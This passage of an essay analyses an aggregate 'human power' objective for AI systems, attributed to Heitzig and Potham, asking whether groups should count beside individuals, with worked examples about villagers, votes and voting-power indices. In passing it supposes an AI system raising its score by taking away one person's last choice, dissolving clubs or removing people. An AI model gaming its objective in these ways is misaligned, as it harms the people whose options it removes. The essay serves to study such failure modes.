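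Including groups can also remove the protection for a person's last bit. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and the system can take away the first person's only choice in order to give the second person 4 bits:

| Term in the sum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| The pair | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total for the two people | 1 | 1.0625 |
| Total including the pair | 1.25 | 1.125 |

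If only people count, the total rises, P falls, and the system leaves the first person alone. Counting the pair as well makes the total fall, because the pair has gone from 2 bits to 4, so the system takes her choice away. A larger ξ would protect her in this case. Heitzig and Potham chose their formula so that one person's gain could not make up for another's loss of her last choice, but when ξ is 1, counting the pair is enough to defeat that purpose.

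Including only organised groups, such as companies, clubs and states, would greatly reduce the number of groups, but the formula would still give powerful ones almost no weight. A state with 20 bits adds 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, to the sum, while a chess club that can't change anything adds 1. If the state lost half its bits, its term would rise only to about a thousandth, so the system would hardly try to prevent the loss.

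Giving the most weight to the weakest makes sense for people, because a person without options is badly off. It is much less clear that anyone is badly off because a chess club can only play chess. The system could also improve its score by dissolving the club, since every group with finite power adds something to the sum. The same is true of people, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics will probably arise. But most of us would object more strongly to removing people than to closing clubs, so designers are less likely to have built in a safeguard for clubs.

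### People as the only units

These problems are a good reason to keep individuals as the only units. Another is that individuals' scores already include much of what groups do for them. A person in a town with a good fire brigade is more likely to keep her house if she wants to, so her capability for that goal is higher. If a trade union reliably wins higher pay, its members can better pursue any goal that money helps with. When an AI system weakens the brigade or the union, these individuals' scores fall.

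It also seems right that a company's power should count only so far as it serves people. If a monopoly gains 3 bits and each of its customers loses 1, an individualist would count the customers' losses and the effects on the owners and employees, but wouldn't count the monopoly's own gain as a separate benefit.

On the other hand, individual scores can leave out the value of being able to decide together. Suppose 99 villagers can build a flood wall only if everybody helps. Like Heitzig and Potham, we average over other people's possible goals, so assume each of the others is equally likely to want the wall or not. A villager who wants the wall will almost certainly not get it, because some of the others won't help, while one who doesn't want it can always block it by refusing to help. A villager's squared capabilities for these two goals add up to about 1, so her power is about zero.

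Now an AI system helps the village set up a majority vote that everyone will respect. A villager who wants the wall gets it about 54 per cent of the time, since the others are evenly split on average and her own vote seldom matters. If she doesn't want the wall, her chance of getting her way has fallen to the same 54 per cent. Her power is log₂(2 × 0.54²), or about −0.78 bits. (If we restore the requirement that some goal is already attained, the numbers change but her power still falls.) A system that counted only individuals would calculate that the vote had made every villager less powerful. But as a group, the villagers can now decide whether there is a wall, and if they all vote for whatever the group's goal is, they have 1 bit of power.

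The result depends on group size. With three villagers, the same vote would raise each person's power from 0.09 to 0.17 bits, because each vote often decides the outcome. The individual score therefore fails mainly in large groups, where each person has little influence. These include most of the groups that political theory is about.

An individualist can reply that people who live in the same valley probably want similar things. If the model reflected this, each villager would be more likely to get the result she wanted from a vote. The individualist can also reply that the wall would protect the villagers' homes, and with them the choices they can make for years afterwards, which Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective would count.

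Both replies seem correct but incomplete. The second is weakest for outcomes that don't give anyone more options later, such as which language a people speaks or whether it has its own state. These outcomes matter greatly to some people, and nobody can bring them about alone.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way individual scores can mislead. Two agents can each reach maximum empowerment by sending each other arbitrary messages and responding predictably, without achieving anything useful together. The paper notes that agents who each maximise their own empowerment don't automatically maximise their joint empowerment. An AI system could likewise raise every villager's score by giving them all better telephones, but still leave them with no way to decide about the wall.

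It is probably best to keep individuals as the units in the sum and to treat the power of groups separately. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue other tasks under a constraint on human power, such as never letting the long-term total fall. A designer could add a constraint that the system must not make a village council or a parliament less able to carry out its decisions. This wouldn't require comparing a parliament's power in bits with a person's, and it would apply only to groups that someone had chosen to protect, though it would leave someone with the power to choose them.

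### No score for a real organisation yet

Nobody appears to have published an attainment-based score for a real firm, parliament or state. The only experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper has one simulated person and one robot on a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The paper mentions groups of people only as a possible way to simplify calculations for large populations. The 2026 paper consists of proofs and small worked examples, and leaves methods for larger models to later work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a single person and leave the case of several people with different goals as an extension.

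The closest published figures for real organisations measure voting power. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) calculates a decisiveness index, the same as Coleman's power to act, for the Council, where the governments of the member states vote on laws. The calculation needs only the voting rules and the countries' populations, with no goals for the European Union or model of how governments vote when the Union pursues them. The paper doesn't claim that a higher index is better, since decisions may be less stable if countries can form winning coalitions in more ways.

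Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a method for monitoring the users of an AI system, which one might also try on a firm. It needs a record of which goal someone was pursuing in each period and which goals were met. They use this record to calculate a lower bound on goal revelation. Suppose a company adopts one of four targets each year, all equally often, and exactly one of the four is met every year. By chance, the target met would be the one adopted a quarter of the time. If the two match 80 per cent of the time, the results provide at least 0.96 bits of information about the company's target. Board minutes and annual accounts could provide most of the data.

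The difficulty is that boards set high targets when they expect a good year and low ones when they expect a recession. The results could then match the targets almost every year even if the company had no influence over the results. To learn about control, an investigator would have to find targets that the board chose for reasons unrelated to its forecasts, and most companies probably have few of those.
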